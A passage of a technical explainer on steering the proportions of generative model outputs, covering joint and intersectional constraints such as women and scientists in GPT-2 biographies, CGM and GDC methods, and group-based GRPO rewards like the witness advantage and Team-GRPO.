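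The obvious remedy would be to train on more professions. CGM-reward would need enough samples from the base model to calculate a multiplier for each profession in advance. CGM-relax does not need this step, and its corrected penalty works with as few as two stories per prompt, so a batch of 512 stories could cover 256 professions instead of eight with 64 stories each. The estimate for any one profession would be very noisy, but the errors would partly cancel across professions and over many training steps. The developer could also draw new prompts for every batch, as Korbak and colleagues did with their conditional algorithm. The policy would then learn from many different requests and have less opportunity to learn a separate correction for each profession on a short list.

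## Several constraints at once

In the story experiment, each of the eight professions had its own prompt, so each could have its own multiplier for gender. A biography generator with a single prompt is harder to control if the developer wants both more women and more scientists. The same biography can count towards both targets, so changing one multiplier shifts both shares. Even when both shares are right, women may be rare among the scientists.

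### Two multipliers that interfere

Suppose we want 50% of biographies to be about women and 40% to be about scientists, and the base model's biographies divide as in the first column of the table. The totals of 7.4% women and 1.5% scientists are what Khalifa and colleagues measured for GPT-2. The 0.02% for women scientists is hypothetical, chosen to make them very rare.

| Biographies | Base model | Multipliers solved separately | Multipliers solved jointly |
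|---|---|---|---|
| Women scientists | 0.02% | 4% | 10% |
| Other women | 7.38% | 36% | 40% |
| Male scientists | 1.48% | 25% | 30% |
| Other men | 91.12% | 35% | 20% |
| All women | 7.4% | 40% | 50% |
| All scientists | 1.5% | 29% | 40% |

On its own, a multiplier of 2.53 for women would produce 50% women. Raising the share of scientists from 1.5% to 40% means increasing their odds by a factor of 44, which takes a multiplier of 3.78. If the developer uses both multipliers in one tilt, the result is only 40% women and 29% scientists.

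Each multiplier lowers the share that the other is meant to raise. Almost 99% of the base model's scientists are men, so favouring scientists brings in mostly men. More than 99% of the women are not scientists, so favouring women brings in mostly people from other fields. If women were as common among scientists as among everyone else, the two attributes would be independent, and the separate multipliers would hit both targets exactly.

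One way to find the right pair is to correct the multipliers in turn. Setting the multiplier for women to 2.53 gives 50% women but lowers the share of scientists from 1.5% to 0.9%. Setting the multiplier for scientists to 4.26 then raises their share to 40% but lowers the share of women to 36%. After one more correction to each, the share of women is 48%, and with further rounds the multipliers settle at 3.21 for women and 4.53 for scientists. GDC instead adjusts all the multipliers together.

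Khalifa and colleagues also consider a developer who has already met some constraints and wants to add another. They prove that the developer can start from the existing target, because among the distributions that meet all the constraints, the one closest to that target is also the closest to the base model. They say the old multipliers can be "directly reused" in the new tilt, but this is true only of their use as starting values, because adding a constraint can change them. In the example, the constraint on scientists moves the multiplier for women from 2.53 to 3.21. They also expect training to benefit from starting with the policy that already imitates the first target, though they did not test this.

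Researchers used constraints on whole collections of outputs to reduce gender bias before anyone applied such constraints to text generators. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) deals with structured prediction, in which a model predicts several connected labels at once. It shows that such models amplify the gender bias in their training data, and it reduces the amplification with "corpus-level constraints", which apply to all the predictions together. Earlier work had used similar constraints to make predictions more accurate. Totals are easier to control when labelling a fixed corpus than when generating text, because software can revise all the predictions until the totals fit. A text generator has to get the proportions right across requests it handles separately.

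### Women among the scientists

The joint solution meets both targets, but only a quarter of the scientists in its biographies are women. The total reaches 50% because women make up two thirds of everyone else.

No other choice of the two multipliers can change this pattern without missing a target. Consider the ratio

(women scientists × other men) / (other women × male scientists)

The odds ratio compares the odds that a scientist is a woman with the odds that a non-scientist is. In the base model it is about one sixth. The tilt multiplies the weight of women scientists by both factors, of other women by the first, of male scientists by the second, and of other men by neither. Each factor appears once in the numerator of the odds ratio and once in the denominator, so both cancel. After the tilt, there is one woman for every three men among scientists and two women for every man among non-scientists,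 so the ratio is still one sixth.

The tilt preserves this association because it makes the smallest change that meets the constraints, and neither constraint sets the share of women scientists. Both are marginal constraints, which apply only to the totals in the last two rows of the table. To balance the scientists, the developer would need an intersectional constraint, which applies to a combination of attributes. The developer would add a third attribute, "a woman and a scientist", with a target of 20%.

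The solution then has a multiplier of 2.51 for women, 3.71 for scientists and an additional 1.79 for women scientists. The third multiplier cancels the association, since e^1.79 is about six, and the other two return almost to the values they had when solved separately. The additional change to the model is small, with the KL divergence from the base model rising from 1.90 to 1.99.

Setting a target for every combination of attributes is difficult because there are so many combinations. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024, and 20 have more than a million. Even a plan with only two genders, five ethnic groups, four age bands and eight professions has 320. Constraining only pairs of attributes requires fewer targets, because ten attributes form just 45 pairs, but it can leave larger combinations unbalanced. For example, half of all scientists and half of all people over 60 could be women while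 every scientist over 60 is a man.

Whether a developer needs intersectional constraints depends on the base model. Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, measured the overlap between women and scientists in the GPT-2 biography generator. Scientists made up 1.8% of its biographies, women 7.5% and women scientists 0.14%. If the two attributes were independent, the last figure would be 0.135%, so women were about equally underrepresented inside and outside science. With these shares, the two marginal constraints alone would make about 51% of the scientists women. The association between gender and profession could be much stronger for another model or profession, so a developer should measure it before deciding.

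### Targets that contradict one another

Some sets of targets are impossible for any generator to meet. If 40% of biographies are about scientists, 45% can't be about women scientists. Other conflicts are harder to see. If 70% of biographies are about women and 40% are about scientists, at least 10% must be about women scientists, because the two shares add up to 110%. A target of 5% for women scientists would contradict the other two. A developer who takes some targets from labour statistics and sets others to an even split could easily create such a conflict.

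Geometry gives a general test of whether a set of targets is attainable. Each biography is a point whose first coordinate is 1 if the subject is a woman and 0 if not, and whose second is 1 if the subject is a scientist and 0 if not. The shares of women and scientists in any mixture are a weighted average of the four possible points, so the attainable pairs fill the square between them. If the base model never writes about women scientists, the corner (1, 1) disappears and the square shrinks to a triangle, in which the two shares can't add up to more than 100%. The targets of 50% women and 40% scientists are inside the triangle, but 70% and 40% are not.

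Smith and colleagues use this condition for any number of attributes. A finite tilt exists if the target lies strictly inside the region of attainable averages. A target on the edge would take an infinite multiplier, because some kinds of text would need probability zero.

A target can also be attainable for the model but not for a sample of its texts. GDC and CGM-reward calculate multipliers by reweighting texts sampled from the base model, so the target must also lie inside the shape that those texts span. A sample of 2,500 biographies from the hypothetical model has a 61% chance of containing no women scientists. Reweighting a sample without any cannot give 70% women and 40% scientists, although the model itself can reach those shares.

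Redundant attributes cause a milder problem. Suppose every biography is about either a woman or a man, and the developer sets a target for each. Adding the same number to both multipliers raises the weight of every text equally, which leaves the distribution unchanged, so no unique pair of multipliers meets the targets. Removing one of the two constraints solves this.

CGM-relax, which penalises the squared gaps between the actual averages and their targets, still has a best policy when the targets conflict. Smith and colleagues prove that this policy minimises the total violation as the KL penalty approaches zero. With targets of 40% scientists and 45% women scientists, both proportions would be 42.5%, so every scientist would be a woman. A developer who doesn't check the remaining gaps might not notice that the targets conflict.

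### Why distant targets need more samples

Even when the sample contains the right kinds of text, the reweighted shares may depend on very few of them. Statisticians often measure this with the effective sample size:

(Σ w(x))² / Σ w(x)²

Here w(x) is the weight that the tilt gives to a sampled text. The result is roughly the number of equally weighted texts that would give an equally precise estimate. It ranges from close to 1, when one text has almost all the weight, to the full number of sampled texts, when all the weights are equal.

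If GDC draws its 20,000 texts from the hypothetical model, the effective sample size is about 5,500 when the only target is half women. Adding the target of 40% scientists reduces it to about 340, and also requiring half of the scientists to be women reduces it to 98.

A sample of 20,000 would contain about four women scientists, and with all three constraints applied, each would carry 5% of the total weight. If the sample contained only two, each would get twice the weight she should, and the resulting tilt would produce 33% women scientists instead of the target of 20%. About a quarter of samples of this size contain two or fewer. The error would not be visible in the calculation, because the reweighted sample would still meet every target exactly.

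The same scarcity affects training. At the start, about two thirds of GDC's batches of 2,048 texts would contain none about a woman scientist, and in the rest, one or two texts would dominate the update.

### Four profession targets for GPT-2

Khalifa and colleagues tested GDC with four constraints at once on the GPT-2 biography generator. They wanted more biographies of people in science and art, and fewer of people in business and sport. A biography counted towards a profession if it contained a word from that profession's list. The lists were crude, with "student" on the science list, and "king" and "communist" on the business list, which also covered politics.

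The last column of the table shows the multipliers an exact tilt would need to produce the final shares, assuming no biography counts towards two professions.

| Profession | Before | Target | After | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% | 3.38 |
| Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% | 1.85 |
| Business and politics | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% | 0.71 |
| Sport | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% | 0.29 |

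When there are several constraints, the sign of a multiplier doesn't show whether a share will rise or fall. Business needed a multiplier of 0.71 even though its share hardly changed, because the growth of science and art would otherwise have reduced it. Sport needed a positive multiplier even though its share fell, because the growth of the other professions would otherwise have reduced it further, to about 9%.

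Business and sport came close to their targets, but science reached only half of its target. Khalifa and colleagues nevertheless describe the results as close to the desired ones for all four professions. GDC's stopping rule allows an error of at most ten percentage points in the reweighted sample. Science missed by 20 points, so at least half of its shortfall probably arose later, when the policy learned to imitate the target distribution.

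The targets were also demanding. They add up to 100%, but at least 57% of the original biographies contained no word from any list. If no biography counted toward two targets, every biography would have needed a listed word, which would put the targets at the limit of what is possible. Some biographies do count twice, such as one about a poet who became a politician, so the targets may have been slightly easier to meet. At least 26% of the final biographies still belonged to none of the four professions.

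### All scientists, half of them women

In four further runs, Khalifa and colleagues combined a pointwise constraint with a distributional one. Every biography had to be about the same profession, and half had to be about women.

| Required profession | Share before | Share after | Women after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 17.5% | 92.9% | 31.9% |
| Art | 11.4% | 88.6% | 36.6% |
| Business and politics | 10.1% | 82.4% | 37.7% |
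| Science | 1.2% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

The pointwise constraint that every biography be about a scientist makes an intersectional constraint unnecessary, because a target of half women overall then also applies among scientists. But each profession then needs its own model.

Professions with larger initial shares also have larger final shares, and science is last. The shares of women follow this order less closely, though science is last there too. The stopping rule explains little of the result for scientists, since it required a target with at least 90% scientists and the policy reached only 74.7%.

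These figures do not show how many of the scientists were women, because a quarter of the biographies were about people who were not scientists. Eikema and colleagues sampled from the trained model and found that 69.0% of the biographies were about scientists, 27.3% about women and 19.6% about women scientists. Women therefore made up 28% of the scientists and 25% of the others, so their share was similar in both groups. The percentages for scientists and for women are slightly lower than those in the table, perhaps because Khalifa and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which leaves out unlikely tokens.

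Eikema and colleagues then added a filter to bring the outputs closer to the target. For each biography from the trained model, the filter divides the target's unnormalised probability by the product of the model's probability and a chosen constant. It keeps the biography with probability equal to the result, or always if the result is above one. A larger constant brings the kept biographies closer to the target but makes the filter discard more.

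When the filter kept one biography in ten, 99.7% of those kept were about scientists and 44.8% were about women. When it kept one in 1,000, the figures were 99.8% and 49.5%. A suitable tilt can therefore meet both constraints almost exactly, even though the trained policy did not.

At the stricter setting, however, filtering the untrained model's output would have taken less work. Software could keep every biography of a woman scientist and one in 12 biographies of male scientists, and discard the rest. By Eikema and colleagues' measurements, this would keep about one biography in 360 and match the target exactly. The trained model saves work only if the developer can accept about 45% women.

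### From ten constraints to a thousand

Smith and colleagues tested much larger numbers of constraints in a simulation without text. Their base model was a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually transforming random noise. Each output was a list of k numbers, and each number was positive half the time, independently of the others. The goal was to make each number positive 80% of the time, which gave k constraints.

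CGM-reward worked well with fewer than ten constraints. With more than 30, calculating its multipliers usually gave no finite answer, even with 100,000 samples from the base model.

The reweighted outputs must average 80% positive numbers, so the sample has to include outputs with at least 80%. With ten constraints, about 5,500 of the 100,000 sampled outputs have eight or more positive numbers. With 30 constraints, only about 70 have 24 or more, and with 40, only about nine have 32 or more. Much of the weight would have to go to those nine, and each of the 40 numbers would still have to be positive in exactly 80% of the weighted sample. Under the correct weights, the effective sample size is about 4,600 with ten constraints, ten with 30 and less than one with 40.

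The correct multiplier was ln 4, or 1.39, for every number. Because the numbers were independent, the researchers could have estimated each multiplier accurately on its own. The joint calculation fails because it must match all the targets at once in a single sample. With real text, a developer seldom knows which attributes are independent, so solving for their multipliers separately risks the kind of error in the first example.

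The limit of 30 is specific to this simulation. If the target were 60% positive numbers instead of 80%, the effective sample would not fall to ten until there were about 235 constraints. For the hypothetical biography model, three constraints were enough to reduce 20,000 texts to 98, because women scientists were so rare.

CGM-relax, which skips this calculation, removed most of the violation even at 1,000 constraints, with batches of 10,000. But the policy moved further from the base model than the constraints required, and this excess grew in proportion to the number of constraints. The required distance, measured in KL divergence, also grows, by about 0.19 per constraint, and reaches about 193 at 1,000 constraints.

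CGM-relax also did better than CGM-reward when the researchers gave CGM-reward the exact multipliers, so poor estimates were not CGM-reward's only problem. The figure of "hundreds of simultaneous constraints" in the paper's abstract comes from this simulation. The practical experiments had at most 99 constraints, and the language experiment had eight, one for each profession.

### Rare events

In a similar simulation, Smith and colleagues tried to halve the probability of a rare kind of output, using batches of 100. Both methods removed about 80–90% of the error when the initial probability was 1%, about half when it was 0.1%, and less for still rarer outputs.

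The result at 0.1% is better than one might expect, given that about nine batches in ten contain no example of the rare output to learn from. Smith and colleagues suspect that larger batches would extend the method to rarer events. They also found that CGM-relax moved further from the base model than CGM-reward did for outputs with an initial probability below 10%.

Making a rare output common seems to be easier. In a second test, the methods accurately raised the probability of a rare output to 80% from starting points as low as 0.1%. This is probably easier because early progress produces more examples for later batches, whereas reducing a rare output makes examples even scarcer. The women scientists in the GPT-2 generator, at 0.14%, were just within the tested range, but those in the hypothetical model, at 0.02%, would be well below it.

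### Animal pictures and protein structures

In two further experiments, Smith and colleagues applied several constraints to models that generate images or proteins. The first experiment used a model that generates pictures of wild animals. About 36% of its pictures showed lions, and fewer than 7% showed foxes or wolves. The target was an equal share for each of six animals. Another AI model identified the animal in each picture.

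CGM-relax reduced the total variation distance from an even split from 0.306 to 0.101, but it introduced new faults. About 8% of the pictures showed animals outside the six classes, and some blended several animals. CGM-reward stayed close to the base model and did not improve the balance.

The second experiment used two models that design protein structures. Parts of a protein chain may coil into helices or stretch into strands, and both models produced too few structures with many strands compared with natural proteins. The researchers imposed up to 99 constraints, each based on a pair of cutoffs. For example, one might require the share of proteins with at most 30% helix and at most 20% strand to match the share in nature. All these constraints cover just two properties, but they are intersectional because they describe how helices and strands occur together.

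CGM-relax used the constraints to bring one model, Genie2, nearly five times closer to natural proteins and the other, ESM3-open, about twice as close. CGM-reward could not use all 99 constraints, because with 2,500 samples its calculation had no solution until the researchers cut them to 15. With those 15, CGM-reward brought Genie2 twice as close and ESM3-open 1.6 times as close, but for Genie2 it produced fewer implausible structures than CGM-relax did.

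Adding randomness was a poor substitute for either method. Raising Genie2's sampling noise also made its structures more varied, but 74% of them failed the plausibility test, compared with 14% after calibration. Raising ESM3-open's sampling temperature led to a failure rate of 97%.

Smith and colleagues recommend trying CGM-reward first when computing time is limited, because it does not require a search for the right penalty constant β. For the protein models, using CGM-reward meant dropping 84 of the 99 constraints before training.

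## Scoring groups of outputs in reinforcement learning

CGM-relax compares the stories in a batch with one another, so each story's score depends on the others. Reinforcement learning can go further by rewarding a set of outputs as a whole. The developer can write the target share directly into such a reward, without first measuring the base model's share.

### Rewards on pairs and larger sets

Suppose a generator answers two separate requests for a biography, and the pair earns 1 point if it contains one woman and one man, and 0 otherwise. If q is the probability that a biography is about a woman, the expected reward is 2q(1 − q). This is 0.14 when 7.4% of biographies are about women, 0.5 when half are, and 0 when all are. Its only peak is at q = 1/2, whatever the base model. The expected reward can curve because it multiplies the probabilities for two texts, while the expected reward on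 single texts is linear in q.

Scoring pairs can also work for other targets. For 30% women, a developer could score a mixed pair 0.3, a pair with two women −0.4, and a pair with two men 0. The expected reward is then 0.6q − q², where q is the probability of a woman, and it peaks at q = 0.3.

With larger sets it is tempting to penalise the squared gap between the set's share of women and the target, but this misses slightly. For sets of ten and a target of 30%, the expected penalty is

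(q − 0.3)² + q(1 − q)/10

The second term is the chance variation that CGM-relax subtracts. It shrinks as q moves towards zero, so the best policy is slightly below the target, at 27.8%, where the reduction in variation outweighs the loss of accuracy. With sets of 100, the best policy is at 29.8%. The error is worse for rare attributes. If the target is 5% and the sets have ten texts, the best policy never produces the attribute. A 50% target avoids the error by symmetry, and the correction in CGM-relax removes it for every target.

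### Why a shared score cancels in GRPO

GRPO already compares each rollout's reward with the average of its group, so it seems well suited to such rewards. The difference is the rollout's advantage, and the update to the policy's parameters is proportional to the average of

advantage × ∇ln π(x)

over the group. The original version also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as *SetPO* (2026) sets out.

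If a group has seven biographies of men and one of a woman, and the target is an even split, the squared gap is 0.14. A developer might therefore give all eight rollouts a reward of −0.14. The group's average is then also −0.14, so every advantage is zero. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, because that is zero too. When Arabi and colleagues tried a shared score of this kind, the gradient was zero at all ten steps. The pair reward fails in the same way if GRPO samples two rollouts per prompt and both receive the pair's score.

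Arabi and colleagues also tested a fix in which they drew 256 rollouts for one prompt, split them into four subgroups of 64, and scored each subgroup by its negative total variation distance from the target. A subgroup that happens to come closer to the target than the others gets a positive advantage, but all 64 rollouts in it share that advantage, including the ones that made the mix worse. Changing a single rollout moves the score by at most 1/64, so most of a rollout's credit depends on how the other 63 happened to turn out. The score also has the sampling bias described above, and for some targets it favours a policy that never produces the rare outcomes.

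### Points for each rollout

The method that Arabi and colleagues propose, the witness advantage, works out how much each rollout should gain or lose from the group's mismatch. It starts from the squared distance between the policy's shares π(x) and the target shares t(x), added up over all possible outcomes x:

Σ (π(x) − t(x))²

Training reduces this distance fastest if it favours each outcome x in proportion to the distance's negative slope, 2(t(x) − π(x)). This value is positive for outcomes that the policy produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often. The name comes from statistics, where a function that shows where two distributions differ in this way is called a witness function.

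The policy's true shares are unknown, so the software estimates them from the group. Each rollout receives

2 × (target share of its outcome − share of that outcome among the other rollouts)

For each man in the group of seven men and one woman, six of the other seven rollouts are also men, so the reward is 2 × (0.5 − 6/7), or −0.71. For the woman, none of the other rollouts are women, so the reward is 2 × (0.5 − 0), or +1. GRPO then subtracts the average reward, −0.5, which leaves −0.21 for each man and +1.5 for the woman.

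Leaving a rollout out of its own count matters because it always matches its own outcome. If 7.4% of the policy's biographies are about women and each biography in a group of eight is included in its own count, the estimated share of women averages 19% for a biography of a woman. For a biography of a man, the estimated share of men averages 93.5%, against a true 92.6%. Including the rollout therefore makes rare outcomes look much more common than they are, which discourages the policy from producing them.

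Arabi and colleagues prove that, before GRPO subtracts the average, the expected update is exactly the negative gradient of the squared distance. This holds for groups of any size, and the distance is zero only at the target. The proof does not cover GRPO's limit on the size of each change or its KL penalty.

Subtracting the average adds a small bias towards common outcomes. A baseline adds no bias when it doesn't depend on the rollout, like the constant in GDC++, but here each biography affects the others' points. One more man in the group of eight lowers every other man's points by 2/7, which lowers the average and so raises his own points relative to it. One more woman lowers the average less, because there are fewer other women in the group. Unless the target is even, the optimum therefore shifts away from an even spread, by at most 1/(G − 2) in total variation distance for groups of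 G rollouts. With a target of 30% women, groups of 64 would produce 29.7% and groups of eight would produce 26.7%.

### Training a small model to draw at random

Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with groups of 64 outputs and a light KL penalty. Each prompt described a probability distribution and asked for one draw from it. The 80 target distributions used in training came from five families, including biased coins and Zipf distributions, in which a few outcomes are common and many are rare. A run took about an hour on a single AI chip.

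One coin was supposed to land heads 0.5% of the time. Training lowered the model's probability of heads from 67.8% to 4.1%, still about eight times the target. Across the training targets outside the Zipf family, the median error fell by 79%, from 0.477 to 0.101. Error here is the total variation distance from the target, minus the distance a perfect sampler would show by chance.

The table compares the witness advantage with supervised training on the stated probabilities. New parameters are settings not used in training, such as a different coin bias, for the training families other than Zipf. New families are types of distribution not used in training. MMLU tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions.

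| | Error, new parameters | Error, new families | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.483 | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training | 0.094 | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Witness advantage | 0.161 | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Supervised training was more accurate than the witness advantage on the training targets and on new parameters, but it damaged the model's other abilities. The witness advantage preserved those abilities and did slightly better on new families, although it removed only 36% of the error there. Both methods beat verbalized sampling on new families. The prompts for new families listed the valid outcomes and the training prompts did not, which may have affected the 36% figure. In a second run, where the training prompts also listed the valid outcomes, the witness advantage removed 24% of the error.

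Opinion surveys gave better results. In a separate run, Arabi and colleagues trained the model on prompts about drawing coloured balls from an urn and on survey questions that stated the share of people in a given country who gave each answer. Training removed 80% to 92% of the error on new prompts of both kinds, and 61% to 72% on an unfamiliar task about the book preferences of demographic groups. When the prompts did not state the shares, so that the model had to infer them from the country or the balls in the urn, training removed 56% to 69%. This run lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.1 percentage points.

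With the repaired group score, the median distance on the non-Zipf training targets ended at 0.55, about where it began, although some families improved. On new families, the difference between the repaired group score and the witness advantage was within the margin of error. The experiment's clearest evidence for giving each rollout separate credit therefore comes from familiar types of distribution.

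Arabi and colleagues also tried keeping only the sign of the witness advantage, so that each rollout earned +1, 0 or −1. Outside the Zipf family, this worked almost as well as the full advantage, with a final distance of 0.151 compared with 0.132. On Zipf targets, the final distance was 0.60, compared with 0.10 for the full advantage. The gap comes from rare outcomes. Among 63 other rollouts, an outcome's share is either zero or at least 1.6%. If its target is 0.1%, the sign is positive whenever the outcome is absent and negative whenever it is present, just as it would be for a target of 1%. Training on signs alone therefore keeps raising the outcome's probability until it reaches about 1.1%. A developer could use signs alone for a target of half women, but would need the size of the advantage to also meet a target for a small minority.

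### When rollouts compete

The factor of two in the witness advantage looks like a detail that a developer could absorb into the step size. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, show why it isn't. They study a similar reward that doubles the target but not the observed share:

2 × target share − share among the other rollouts

GRPO can push the policy the wrong way with this reward, even though the reward's expected value is highest exactly when the policy matches the target. Suppose the target is 30% women and a group has two women and six men, so women are slightly too rare. The reward is 0.6 − 1/7, or 0.46, for each woman and 1.4 − 5/7, or 0.69, for each man. Subtracting the group's mean reward gives the women negative advantages, so training makes women even rarer.

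Each rollout affects the rewards of the others. One more rollout with a man lowers the reward of every other rollout with a man, and an update that raises the group's total reward would count this loss against the added rollout. GRPO instead compares the added rollout with the group's average reward, which that rollout has lowered. Gao and colleagues prove that, in a group of K rollouts, GRPO gives a rollout's effect on the others a weight of −1/(K − 1), when the weight should be +1. They compare this to a tournament in which players gain by harming their rivals. The doubled share in the witness advantage accounts for most of a rollout's effect on the others, so only a small bias remains.

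They also propose a correction, Team-GRPO, which removes each rollout from the group in turn, recalculates the average reward, and credits the rollout with K times the difference it made. In the group with two women and six men, each woman now receives +0.46 and each man −0.15, so training moves towards the target. For rewards that compare rollouts in pairs, the correction requires only arithmetic on numbers the software already has.

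The next table applies their formulas to a target of 30% women and shows where training would settle if the policy could take any value.

| Rollouts per prompt | GRPO, share not doubled | GRPO, witness advantage | Team-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 4 | 0% | 20% | 30% |
| 8 | 3% | 27% | 30% |
| 64 | 9% | 30% | 30% |

Gao and colleagues tested these predictions on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, which answered survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. On unseen questions, the untrained model had a squared error of 0.20. With two rollouts per question, GRPO with the undoubled share raised the error to 0.49 by giving almost everyone the majority opinion, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08. With four rollouts, the final error was 0.096 for the witness advantage and 0.074 for Team-GRPO. With eight, the two were practically equal. The witness advantage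 is therefore biased, but the bias is unimportant for groups of 64, the size Arabi and colleagues used.

### From an even mix to any stated mix

Oron Anschel and colleagues introduced GAPO, an earlier method that aims for an even mix of all valid answers, in 2025. According to Arabi and colleagues, its reward is one minus the difference between an answer's share of the group and its share under an even spread. In the group of seven men and one woman, the reward would be 1 − (0.875 − 0.5), or 0.63, for each man and 1.38 for the woman. Each rollout is included in the group share used to calculate its own reward, and the formula does not allow for a target such as 30%.

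According to Gao and colleagues, GAPO's developers argue that GRPO remains unbiased with this reward because the reward doesn't contain the policy's parameters. The argument is mistaken because each rollout changes the rewards of the others. The error is harmless if all valid answers are equally good and the group has more than two rollouts, since the best policy is still an even mix. It matters when the reward also includes quality. Under GRPO, a bonus for differing from the other rollouts then has less than half its intended weight, and no weight with two rollouts. In a test with four options of unequal quality, a policy trained on groups of two rollouts always chose the best option, even when the bonus was five times the difference in quality between the best and worst options.

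*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) extends GAPO's reward to any specified mix of categories. Each rollout's reward is the target share of its category minus that category's actual share of the group. This reward is based on squared distance, but the paper also derives rewards from other measures, including both directions of KL divergence, which can respond much more strongly to rare categories. Suppose solutions in Hindi should make up 20% of a group but account for only one of 16. The squared-distance reward for that solution is 0.14, and could never exceed 0.2. The reward based on the KL divergence of the target from the policy is 2.2, and grows as Hindi becomes rarer.

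One experiment trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems in five human languages and programming problems in five programming languages. The reward depended on both the mix of languages and the correctness of the answers. In mathematics, the model produced a nearly even mix with all four distances used to compare the mix with its target. When the target excluded two languages and divided the rest equally, training with the squared distance matched the target worst on all three sets of problems. In programming, the resulting mix had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.095 from that target, compared with 0.006 for the best alternative.

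Training the model to match a mix lowered its accuracy somewhat. The model solved 86.7% of the easier mathematics problems when trained for correctness alone, and 80% to 84% when trained for the mix as well. In programming, the rates were 38% without the mix target and 32% to 35% with it. Part of this loss is unavoidable if the target requires languages in which the model is weaker. When the model was trained for correctness alone, its initially even mix drifted towards Chinese on one set of mathematics problems and Spanish on the other, although the prompts did not favour any language.

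Kulkarni and colleagues compute the shares separately for each prompt, so their method can express a conditional constraint, and the target can differ by profession. In their experiments, they used the same target for every prompt. They also describe a version that pools the counts from many prompts and so controls only the overall mix.

This kind of reward cannot favour a category that is missing from the group. If every rollout is in the same category, they all receive the same points, which cancel out. A generator that produces women 7.4% of the time would produce none in 54% of groups of eight, and in fewer than 1% of groups of 64. The untrained Qwen model wrote almost all its solutions in English, so Kulkarni and colleagues first trained it on examples in all five languages. Even so, in some runs a required language fell to less than 2% of the solutions, and the reward could then do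 little to bring it back.

### Balancing patients in medical conversations

Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, balanced gender in a model's outputs to protect privacy. A company that trains a model on medical records may not want outsiders to learn what share of the patients were women, but anyone can estimate that share by generating many conversations and counting. Moving the share in the outputs to a fixed value hides the original figure.

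Their property-ratio reward is simpler than the witness advantage. In each training step, the software samples 500 conversations and calculates the share with a female patient. If the share is below the target, every conversation with a female patient gets a reward of 1 and every one with a male patient gets 0. If it is above the target, the rewards are reversed. If it is within a small tolerance of the target, all rewards are zero and training stops. With two categories, this is equivalent to the sign-only version of the witness advantage, as Arabi and colleagues point out, except that the share used to score each rollout includes that rollout.

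Huang and colleagues use the original GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, so the simplicity of their reward makes little difference. After this division, any reward with one value for women and a lower value for men gives the same result. In a group of one woman and seven men, the woman always receives +2.65 and each man −0.38. For a single 50/50 target, the witness advantage, GAPO and the property-ratio reward would therefore train the model identically as long as women are too rare. The division also keeps the push toward the target from fading as the model gets close. In a batch with 48% women, each woman would still receive +1.04 and each man −0.96. Without the tolerance, the policy would keep swinging back and forth across the target.

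Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on conversations in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women, then trained it with a reward for reaching 50%. When the model wrote whole conversations, the share of women missed the target by an average of 14 percentage points before this training and 3.5 afterwards. Retraining on a balanced selection of the original data did about as well, with an error of 3.0 points. The reward barely affected the model's performance on medical questions. On four prompts that differed from those in training, the error fell only from 14 points to 8.6.

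DPO also worked here, with errors of 4.3 points on the training prompts and 5.8 on the new ones, although it failed in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues built their pairs differently, by measuring the model's current gender share and always preferring whichever gender was too rare. They then kept the version of the model that came closest to 50% on a validation test. The pairs determined only the direction of the change, so the developers had to choose when to stop. Longer training on such one-sided pairs would push the share past the target.

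They also tried to reduce two diagnoses to 5% of the conversations each. The error for digestive disorders fell from 8.5 points to 2.8, and the error for mental disorders from 3.0 to 1.2. This shows that a group-based reward can handle more than one target, but they tested only two attributes and three models.

### Variety without a target

Many group-based rewards encourage variety without specifying a target distribution. *SetPO* rewards each rollout for how much it adds to the diversity of its group, to keep the model from solving every problem in the same way. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines a quality score with a measure of how much the rollouts differ in meaning. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) also places GAPO in this family, although GAPO implies a specific target,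 a uniform distribution.

The distinction matters in practice because more variety doesn't guarantee the right proportions, as with verbalized sampling. A stated target may even require less variety. For the coin with 0.5% heads, for example, the untrained model's draws were much closer to an even split than they should have been.

Gao and colleagues tested a reward like that of Li and colleagues on open-ended requests, counting how many clearly different answers a model gave in ten attempts. The untrained model averaged 4.3. GRPO with pairs of rollouts reduced this to 2.7, even though the reward included a bonus for diversity. Team-GRPO raised it to 4.6. When asked for a random prime number below 50, the model trained with GRPO answered 23 in seven of ten attempts. The model trained with Team-GRPO named six different primes, but its reward did not require it to name each one equally often.

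### Longer texts

Most outcomes in the experiments by Arabi and colleagues were single words or numbers. A program extracted the answer from each response and compared it with a list of possible outcomes. In their most complex task, each prompt named a parent and its children, and the model had to pick a random pair of siblings. Training reduced the error on this task by 35% to 47%.

Two full biographies will almost never match word for word, so comparing whole texts would show every rollout as unique. Sorting texts into a few categories solves this. Kulkarni and colleagues sorted complete solutions by language, and Huang and colleagues sorted conversations by the patient's gender. For the biography generator, a classifier could return "woman", "man" or "unclear", and the formula for the witness advantage would apply unchanged. The developer could set the target for "unclear" to zero or to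 some acceptable share. This avoids the increase in unclear stories that can result from setting a target for the difference between women and men.

The classifier then determines what the policy learns. If it works by counting pronouns, it might label a biography of a man that often mentions his mother as one about a woman, and training would reward that biography.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) applies GRPO to stories, with a score for how close a group comes to an even mix of subtypes and a penalty for texts that are too short or malformed. The credit problem arises here as well, because if all the stories in a group received the same score for the mix, centring would remove that score and leave only the penalty.

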